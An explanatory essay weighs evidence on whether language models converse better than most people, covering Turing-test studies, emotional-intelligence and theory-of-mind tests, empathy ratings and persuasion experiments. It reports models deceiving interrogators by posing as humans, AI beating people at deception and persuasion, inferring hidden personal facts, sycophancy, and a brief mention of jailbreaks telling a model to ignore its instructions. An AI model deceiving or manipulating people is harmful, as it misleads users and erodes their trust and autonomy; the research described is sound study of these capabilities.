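# Do large language models already converse more intelligently than most people, and what follows if they do?

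## What it means to converse better than most people

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a vast body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly, and then train further to answer people. A chatbot is a program that uses such a model to hold conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made chatbots familiar, and by 2026 more than a billion people were using them to talk about homework, contracts, symptoms and politics. Whether chatbots now converse more intelligently than most people is partly a question of measurement and partly a question of what the words mean. Much of the disagreement is between people who are answering different questions.

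### How a chatbot produces a reply

The program contains a network of simple processing units. The connections between them have adjustable strengths, called weights, which store whatever the model has learned from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets these weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The resulting model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to be helpful, and it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it again through reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewarding the outputs that people prefer and penalising the ones they dislike. When a user then sends a message, the model processes the conversation so far and generates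 its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Newer systems also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A system without the extra step answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line, claiming that white sugar appears dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean, though some of its reasoning was muddled. The wrong answer was as fluent as the right one, so people who judge a conversation by how it reads could miss such an error.

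Once a model is trained, its weights are a file that a company can load onto as many machines as it can afford. Training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated the capacity at about 7 million "digital workers" by dividing the tokens that AI systems process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. The estimate covers only tasks that the systems could already do, so it measures volume, not skill. No person can match that volume, because even the most persuasive person can sit down with only one stranger at a time.

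### From Turing's game to an essay of 2023

The idea of judging a machine by its conversation goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

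The imitation game tests whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person, not whether the machine converses better than people do. Turing recognized that a machine that answered every sum correctly would give itself away, so one programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. He also conceded that the game might be unfair to machines, since a man pretending to be a computer would fail at once on arithmetic, and nobody would conclude that he could not think. Language models have since passed versions of the test, which is evidence that they can imitate people, but a program could pass while being a fairly ordinary conversationalist.

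In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a bolder claim in the magazine *Noema*. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argued that the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability) had already arrived. They based this on the range of things the new models could do. Earlier systems did one job, such as playing chess or diagnosing bacterial infections. The new models handled almost any topic, many kinds of task, several media and dozens of languages, and could take on a new task from a description in the prompt. They acknowledged that the models invented citations and got arithmetic wrong, and compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians count as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though every later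 computer outclassed it.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes-or-no answer, and they warned against mistaking fluency for intelligence. They named this error after Chauncey Gardiner, the film character whom everyone takes seriously because of how he looks. Their thesis was a minority view. According to *Beyond Turing* in Communications of the ACM, most computer scientists around 2024 still did not consider machines the intellectual equals of people, and they had no agreed way to measure whether they were. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, one of the researchers in that article, thought people had taken Turing's game too literally, as a defined test, when he meant it as a way of thinking about the problem.

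### What the claim includes

The claim is that a current model scores above the median adult, and so above at least half of adults, on the abilities used in open-ended text conversation. The claim is about performance, but people often take it to mean more.

Readers may take the claim that models converse better than most people to mean that the models are conscious. Turing addressed consciousness in 1950, because the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said the year before that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions it really felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks without being that person, and that in practice we assume other people do. Examiners similarly rely on a student's answers when they ask questions aloud to find out whether the student has understood the material or only memorised it. Turing accepted that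 consciousness is mysterious, but he thought we could judge a machine's answers without solving the mystery. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued similarly that no theory of consciousness would change a system's measured competence at any task. Nor is a high score in conversation evidence of feeling.

The claim also doesn't imply that models can do every job. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal) could not yet manage the planning and the range of complex tasks needed to automate many jobs fully. Parts of that judgement are now out of date, especially for software, where agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a chatbot that explains a diagnosis more clearly than a nurse still cannot do the physical parts of the nurse's job, such as turning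 a patient over in bed.

Finally, conversing better than most people does not require surpassing the best experts. A system just above the median may still converse less well than every barrister and diplomat. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, who argued with three colleagues in *Nature* in 2026 that current models have general intelligence, told Erika Johnson of UC San Diego that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. He noted that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. Models have outdone specialists in some fields, especially mathematics, but that shows little about the median adult's strengths, which may lie in quite different areas.

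### The abilities behind a conversation

No single test measures conversation, so researchers test its parts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides a useful inventory. It divides human cognition into ten faculties, each covering narrower abilities, and proposes ranking AI systems against people on each faculty. Some of the abilities, such as controlling a body or perceiving sound, matter little to typed conversation. The ones that matter fall into four groups.

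A good talker has to read the other person. In the DeepMind inventory this is theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else believes, wants or feels. This ability and a grasp of social norms are also much of what makes a program seem human. The inventory lists persuasion, the ability to influence attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, beside negotiation and deception, with a note that it may count as harmful depending on the context. Reasoning includes deduction, generalising from examples, guessing at the best explanation and drawing analogies. A good talker also has to stay accurate and consistent over many turns, which takes memory and metacognition, the ability to judge how likely one is to be right, notice one's mistakes and keep track of where information came from. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is a failure in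 this area.

A speaker can have one of these abilities and lack another. Someone may persuade with false claims, or reason well and misjudge the listener completely, so an overall verdict depends on how much weight each ability gets. Measurement is a further problem, because conversation relies heavily on metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, where Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in test coverage. They found plenty of useful tests of problem solving and world knowledge.

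### Who "most people" are

To rank a system against people, researchers need a human baseline, meaning the scores of a specified group on the same task. Burnell and colleagues would give a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same instructions and tools as the system, then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Because the sample leaves out adults with less schooling, its median score is probably a little higher than that of all adults.

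Other choices raise it further. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. These percentages measure how closely each model matches such an adult across ten domains, not the share of people it outscored. A severe weakness in storing long-term memories counted heavily against GPT-5.

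When people's scores follow the familiar bell curve, a short formula gives the share of people whom a system exceeds:

share exceeded = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here x is the system's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. The function Φ converts a number of SDs from the average into the proportion of a bell curve that lies below that point. On a test with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, as on most IQ scales, a system that scores 115 is (115 − 100)/15 = 1 SD above average. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the system scores higher than about 84% of people.

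The formula doesn't measure how large the lead is in practice. Where people differ little, a small advantage is enough for a high rank. Suppose that people answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly on average, with an SD of 2. A system with 92 correct answers also exceeds 84% of them, but it has answered only two more questions correctly than the average person.

A study of social norms shows what else a rank can hide. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviours are in different settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each of 555 scenarios, and no participant came closer to the averages than the model did. In a later round, GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of participants.

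But the model had to predict the group's average, while each participant gave a personal rating. Someone who sincerely thinks it fine to cry on a bus therefore counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison on the ground that a personal rating is really a report of a shared norm. That is reasonable up to a point, but the model still had the advantage of being asked directly for the average. The model could also answer in decimals, while people had to pick whole numbers. This mattered less, since GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants when its answers were rounded. Despite its near-perfect rank, GPT-4.5 made some strange errors. For example, it put the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at about 3 on a scale from 0 to 9, where people averaged 7.7.

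"Better than most people" is also ambiguous because conversation draws on several abilities, and the phrase could mean better on each of them or better on average. If four abilities were unrelated, only one person in sixteen would be above the median on all four. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share would be larger, but still below half. Being above the median on every ability is therefore a stricter standard than the phrase suggests. A system that excels at three abilities and fails at the fourth might have a higher average than one that meets this standard, yet be a worse conversation partner.

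A system can also score above the average and still below most people. If four people score 70 and one scores 10, the average is 58, so a system that scores 60 is above average but below four of the five people. Even when scores follow bell curves, the group with the higher average may win only slightly more than half of single encounters, because performance varies. In 1992, McGraw and Wong proposed a statistic for this, the chance that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from another. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, calculates it by dividing the difference between the two averages by the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, then applying Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Young American men average 69.7 inches in height and women 64.3, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.6, so a randomly chosen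 man has a 92% chance of being taller than a randomly chosen woman.

If the system from the IQ example averages 115 but varies from one conversation to the next with an SD of 15, its chance of outscoring a random person in a single encounter falls from 84% to about 76%, or Φ(15/21.2). When the averages are only a fifth of an SD apart, as in one case Wuensch tabulates, the side with the higher average wins 56% of the time. Few people would notice so small an advantage in conversation.

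### How to read the experiments

Tests with right answers give scores directly. Persuasion is harder to measure because people's opinions drift on their own. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, then divide them at random. Half talk with a chatbot that argues for the policy. The other half, the control group, have a control conversation about something unrelated. Average support rises by 8 points in the first group and by 1 in the control group. The control group's rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, including any change from people answering a little differently the second time, so the effect of the persuasion is 7 percentage points. A percentage point is one step on the 0–100 scale, so a move from 50 to 57 is a rise of 7 percentage points, but 14 percent.

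Another 1,000 people would have produced a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of an experiment. If individual shifts in this example have an SD of 25 points, the interval runs from about 4 to 10 points. This range excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the effect.

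Comparing two persuaders takes more data. Suppose a third group of 500 people talk with a human persuader and end up 5 points above the control group. The chatbot is ahead by 2 points, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 5, so we can't yet tell which persuades better. Ranks are similarly uncertain. If a system outscores 55 people in a random sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population it outscores runs from about 45% to 65%, which isn't enough to show that it outscores most people.

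## Passing for a person and reading other people

Passing for human is a different social skill from understanding people. Researchers measure the first with versions of Turing's imitation game, and the second with tests of emotional understanding, puzzles about what other people believe, and ratings of sympathetic replies. Models now score well on both, though a high score in the imitation game is harder to interpret than it seems.

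### The three-party Turing test

The most thorough version of the game so far is in Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once. One witness was another participant and the other was a program, and both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator picked the one they thought was human. Participants played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

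Many earlier studies used a simpler game in which the interrogator judged whether a single witness was human. With two witnesses, the interrogator knows that exactly one is a person and can compare their answers. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators had correctly identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time in this two-witness format.

The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA served as a check, because interrogators who were guessing would choose it as the human about half the time. The language models received one of two written prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows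 internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed each reply for a few moments, depending on the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not reveal the programs.

The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the program as the human.

| Program and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
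| Llama 3.1 405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won half as often, and its results were not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear humanlike but were not as good at figuring out how to do so.

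Jones and Bergen think the need for a human-written persona doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs instructions of some kind and a developer could train the same behaviour into a model permanently. That seems right if the question is what a model can do. But the persona was also the best of five prompts they had tried beforehand on seven models, so 73% is closer to a best case than to what a user would see by default. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

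Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined when he wrote about chess and arithmetic. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation.

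These habits did not work well. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the training data contain so much writing about experiences like love or the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few tried this, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

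### What a rate above 50% means

If interrogators can't tell a program from a person, they should pick it as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 far more often, so on average they found it more convincing than the real person in the other window. They judged each witness against their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some even chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

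The win rate is McGraw and Wong's statistic for single encounters, applied to how human a witness seems. If that quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for people and for the model, the win rate equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. A win rate of 73% then gives a d of nearly 0.9, which puts GPT-4.5's average above roughly 80% of human performances on this one quality.

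The same result also shows that the imitation was imperfect. Anyone who knew about the pattern could have guessed that the more convincing witness was the program and been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen concede that in one sense a program that differs reliably from people has failed a test of indistinguishability, even if it differs by seeming "better". They reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so a program can seem more human than most of them, just as it might write better poetry than most of them.

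A win rate above 50% is weaker evidence about intelligence. One of the most reliable reasons interrogators gave for judging a witness human was that it did not know something any AI would know. As Turing foresaw, a model has to hide some of its ability in order to win. The persona helps hide it, since interrogators would not expect a shy teenager to explain tax law. A witness might lose because its answers were unusually clear, well-informed and patient. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

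The test directly measures deception. Jones called it "a game about lying for the models" and said they seem to be very good at it. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, also reported that AI systems beat people at deception. Skill at deception is not a virtue in most everyday conversation, but it includes the ability to anticipate what another person expects to hear, which is a real social skill.

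### Longer games, other languages and other voices

Five minutes gives interrogators little time to detect a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 67%, so its lead over people was narrow and could have been tiny.

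The fall from 73% to 59% may not be due to the extra time, because the model changed as well. Llama offers a fairer comparison. Among Prolific participants, it won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the longer ones, but with about 150 games in each condition, that drop could be chance. Longer conversations may help interrogators, but ten more minutes did not help them enough to identify either model.

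Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because there is much less Finnish than English to train on, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In May 2026 they had 36 people play games of 30 to 100 minutes against GPT-5.2. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own persona prompt. It produced a prompt to play a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids constantly agreeing with people. This partly answers Bergen's doubt, since a newer model could produce its own instructions for looking human.

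Seventeen judges correctly identified the person, sixteen chose the model and three were undecided. That is close to what guessing would produce, but with so few games it is also compatible with judges who are right nearly 70% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could recognize even an obvious machine. The long games were less demanding than they sound, because judges asked only about five questions on average. The software also gave GPT-5.2 a rough length for each answer, to match the person's, which removed an obvious clue that judges would have in real conversations.

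In the Finnish study, sixteen judges said they took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer. Of the 23 exchanges in which they did so, they were right in two and wrong in fifteen. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in slangy Finnish with a missing comma, said not to worry about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge relied on the slang rather than on how specific the advice was. Judges did better when they asked about a witness's personal life or tested known weaknesses of language models.

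Models still have trouble passing as members of some groups. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Experts in AI or psychology might also catch models that ordinary people miss, but Jones and Bergen leave that test to future work. In their experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others, but using a chatbot every day does not make someone a trained examiner.

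Results vary considerably with the format of the test. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner and judged whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. Machines have found it harder to pass in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and all judged one another, and participants still sometimes mistook models for people. People also have difficulty when there is no conversation. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues asked 214 people whether written texts in ten genres came from a person or a machine, and their answers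 were right about 59% of the time.

So a well-prompted model can pass for a stranger in a short typed chat, which is different from passing for a particular friend over months and in person.

### Choosing the right emotion

Psychologists have long tested how well people understand emotions, so models' scores can be compared with people's. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The questions describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or what the best response would be. In one, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being congratulated for it. Michael could argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent it silently or steal an idea in return. The test counts talking to the superior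 as correct.

The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people psychologists originally used to validate the tests. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, a score of 81% would be higher than about 95% of theirs. These models are now old.

The test questions and answers may have been in the models' training data, because researchers publish such tests and discuss them in print. Schlegel and colleagues addressed this concern indirectly by having ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, then giving the old and new versions to 467 people. The two sets were equally difficult, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.46. A program that had only memorised the answers would be very unlikely to write new questions that work this well.

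The reply is good but incomplete. It shows that a model can invent an emotional situation and a sensible answer to it, which requires much the same knowledge as choosing the answer. But people took the new tests, so we still don't know how much the models' 81% would fall on questions they had never seen.

The tests are also easier than real life, perhaps especially for models, because someone has already noticed what matters about Michael's situation and written it down in a few sentences. In a conversation, Michael might say only that work is fine and change the subject. A good friend would notice that something was wrong, but multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model would.

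### Inferring what others believe and hide

Following a conversation often requires keeping track of what someone else believes, even when the belief is false. Kosinski (2024) tested language models on this in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. In one story, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn that she has never seen inside, and the reader has to work out that she expects chocolate. GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 new tasks like this, about as many as six-year-old children do.

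Models may have memorised these tests too, since stories about false beliefs have been common in child psychology since the 1980s. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate, apparently giving the usual answer for that type of story. Kosinski's published tasks guard against this by pairing each false-belief story with close variants in which the character knows the truth. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly, so the usual answer alone would not have been enough. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors under this rule, which suggests that the failure Ullman found was limited to a particular generation of models.

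*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 adults on false beliefs, irony, hints, misdirection and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on everything except faux pas. In a typical faux pas story, a guest tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, unaware that they are new. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful but gave no definite answer when asked whether the guest knew the curtains were new, because the story didn't include that information. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it usually answered correctly. Its problem was excessive caution, which can be nearly as unhelpful in conversation as a failure to understand.

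Meta's Llama 2 appeared to outperform people on tests of recognizing faux pas because it answered that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact in almost any story, whether or not that made sense. A high score can therefore come from a bias that happens to match the answer key, and only altered versions of the questions reveal it.

Adults find it hard to follow longer chains of belief, such as "Anna thinks that Ben believes that Carla knows". Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested chains of up to six steps. GPT-4 was correct on 93% of the six-step statements, clearly better than the adults' 82%, though few conversations depend on a sixth step. Part of the difficulty for people is remembering the story, while a model has the entire text available when it answers.

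A more natural task is to work out something that a person has not said about themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had people and 35 models play a game in which they tried to infer hidden personal facts from a conversation. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes this work as part of two years of studies on influence, with more than 80,000 participants in all. The game avoids two weaknesses of the story tests. A participant's private facts are unlikely to be in the training data, and guesses can be checked against those facts, whereas the best response to Michael's colleague is a matter of judgement.

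But a player can also guess correctly from a stereotype, without reading the person. Someone who hears that a stranger is a nurse and guesses that the stranger is a woman will usually be right, even after learning nothing from the way she talks. Separating insight from stereotype requires comparing each player's score with the score the same player would get from a bare description. However, both kinds of guess would be equally useful to a salesman or a fraudster, so the distinction may not matter much for judging risk.

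### Writing a kind reply

Empathy is one of the areas where models have done best in blind comparisons, though it is the ability people are most reluctant to grant to machines. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Health professionals who did not know which reply was which preferred the chatbot's in 79% of evaluations. They rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

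The doctors were volunteers who typed quick answers to strangers. Their answers averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. Raters may have taken the extra length as a sign of concern, as a patient might. A stricter comparison would hold length constant, as Segersven and Henttonen did in Finland.

Still, length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a real situation they were in and then judge the reply they received. The AI's replies made them feel more heard than replies from other participants. The AI was also better at identifying which emotions the writers felt, a skill that adding words can't improve. The human writers in these comparisons were not always hurried or untrained, either. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than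 expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found in four experiments with 556 raters that people judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew who had written them. But these raters were reading about somebody else's troubles, and a crisis worker's skill may show mostly in the third or fourth exchange.

A more basic objection is that a model can choose the right words without caring about anyone. The usual reply is that the words help the person in distress either way, and that professionals also comfort people on days when they feel little. This reply is good enough for a measure of conversational skill.

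But people often want more from sympathy than skill. In nine studies with more than 6,000 people, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*) showed participants AI-written replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants found the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they believed it came from a person. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it remained when the researchers varied the length. When participants could choose whom to turn to for emotional support, they consistently chose a person. A message from a friend is also evidence that the friend has spent time on you and might show up when you need help. A blind rating removes that evidence, so a chatbot can outscore a friend who writes clumsily.

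## Changing minds: models against ordinary and expert persuaders

Skill at persuasion is easier to measure than skill at sympathy, because researchers can ask for someone's opinion before and after a conversation and see how far it moved. In the studies available up to early 2025, models looked roughly as persuasive as people. They have since beaten championship debaters and professional fundraisers, though by margins that few listeners would notice.

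### How the contest worked

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, the participant to be persuaded first rated a stance on British policy. One stance was that Britain should remain a monarchy despite the public expense and the lack of an elected head of state. The rating was the average of three answers on a 0–100 scale.

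The software then randomly assigned the persuadee to a human persuader or a model, and the two exchanged typed messages for up to ten turns, though the persuadee could leave after the second. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated the stance again. Other persuadees, as a control, discussed something non-political with a model.

The researchers did not tell the persuadees whether they were talking to a person. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, they disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. These rules made the comparison cleaner but slowed the human persuaders down. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a campaigner in an ordinary chat could paste in a prepared answer.

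The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the opinion experiments, the researchers told all the models to persuade by providing information, because an earlier experiment had found that this strategy worked best. The models therefore had a tested strategy from the start, while most of their human opponents had to work out their own.

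### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The table shows how far AI was ahead of each group of human persuaders, in percentage points of attitude change.

| Human persuaders | Selection, preparation and pay | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited on Prolific without a test of skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion tournament; competed for cash prizes | 5.6 |
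| Elite debaters | Had competed at world championships; chose their issues, researched them and practised; £1,000 bonuses on offer | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; saw the issues a week ahead; £140 an hour plus the chance of prizes | 5.9 |
| Coached elite debaters | Trained further with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

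The lead over random laypeople is the most direct evidence on whether models outperform a typical person. The other groups help answer the objection that participants on a survey website have little reason to argue well. The debaters had both the skill and the incentive, and they were about 3.6 points more persuasive than the laypeople. AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that.

Before the first experiment, the debaters each held about five practice conversations with real persuadees, but they did not find out how persuasive they had been. The tournament winners learned only whether they had reached the next round. This was a handicap, because it is hard to improve without seeing the results. In the second experiment, a coaching tool let the debaters review their past performance, practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. The AI still led by 4.1 points.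 With roughly 1,000 conversations per group, the half-point improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

Two other explanations for AI's lead are weak. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but they did not become less effective as they went on, so tiredness was probably not the cause. In the first two experiments, persuadees dropped out somewhat more often when their partner was human. If those dropouts had been unusually easy to persuade, the results would have understated how persuasive humans were. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the lead under pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts, and AI remained ahead.

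### A few points ahead of nearly everyone

The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of the 318 human persuaders was, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's. This is mainly because people differ so little from one another in persuasiveness, so it doesn't imply an enormous gap between them and the AI.

In this analysis AI had an effect of 13.9 points, and the standard deviation between human persuaders was only about 0.7 points. If the elite debaters averaged 4.6 points less than AI, or 9.3, the percentile formula gives

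share exceeded = Φ((13.9 − 9.3)/0.7) = Φ(6.6)

which is so close to 100% that the remainder is meaningless. Nobody should trust a bell curve that far from its centre, but the arithmetic does explain the ranking. A debater two SDs better than the average debater would have an effect of about 10.7 points, still three points short of AI.

The same gap is modest for the listener. Someone who begins at 50 on the monarchy question, and would have stayed there after a control conversation, ends on average at about 59 after talking to a debater and 64 after talking to AI. Individual reactions vary far more than this. If their standard deviation is 25 points, as in the earlier example of a persuasion experiment, a random conversation with AI moves someone further than a random conversation with an elite debater about 55% of the time, and further than one with a random layperson about 59% of the time.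 AI can therefore be more persuasive on average than practically every human persuader and still have the smaller effect in more than 40% of such comparisons.

It is less clear why people differ so little in persuasiveness. Random laypeople moved opinions by nearly 6 points, so perhaps much of the effect comes from hearing any reasonable case for a view one hasn't considered. The rest may depend more on the issue and the listener than on the speaker's talent. The statistical method may also hide some exceptional persuaders. It pulls a person's estimate towards the average when it rests on few conversations, since a run of good results may be luck. The 318 estimates are therefore strong evidence about ordinary experts, but weaker evidence that no exceptional person could persuade better than AI.

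All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, so AI's advantage might disappear against a trusted friend or a family doctor. Humans may also be more persuasive face to face.

### From opinions to money and signatures

In the fourth experiment, persuadees made a decision about real money rather than just moving a slider on a survey. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

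The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control group, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, or about 7p. The people being persuaded also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which fits the blind comparisons of sympathetic replies.

The ratio of more than three to one is impressive, but the sums are tiny. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real donations. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost about £23 and raised 7p. No charity would raise money that way, and canvassers who normally ask for regular gifts in person were working under unfamiliar conditions. The experiment is good evidence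 that AI's advantage can extend to choices that cost people money, but it doesn't show who would persuade more people to donate £10 a month.

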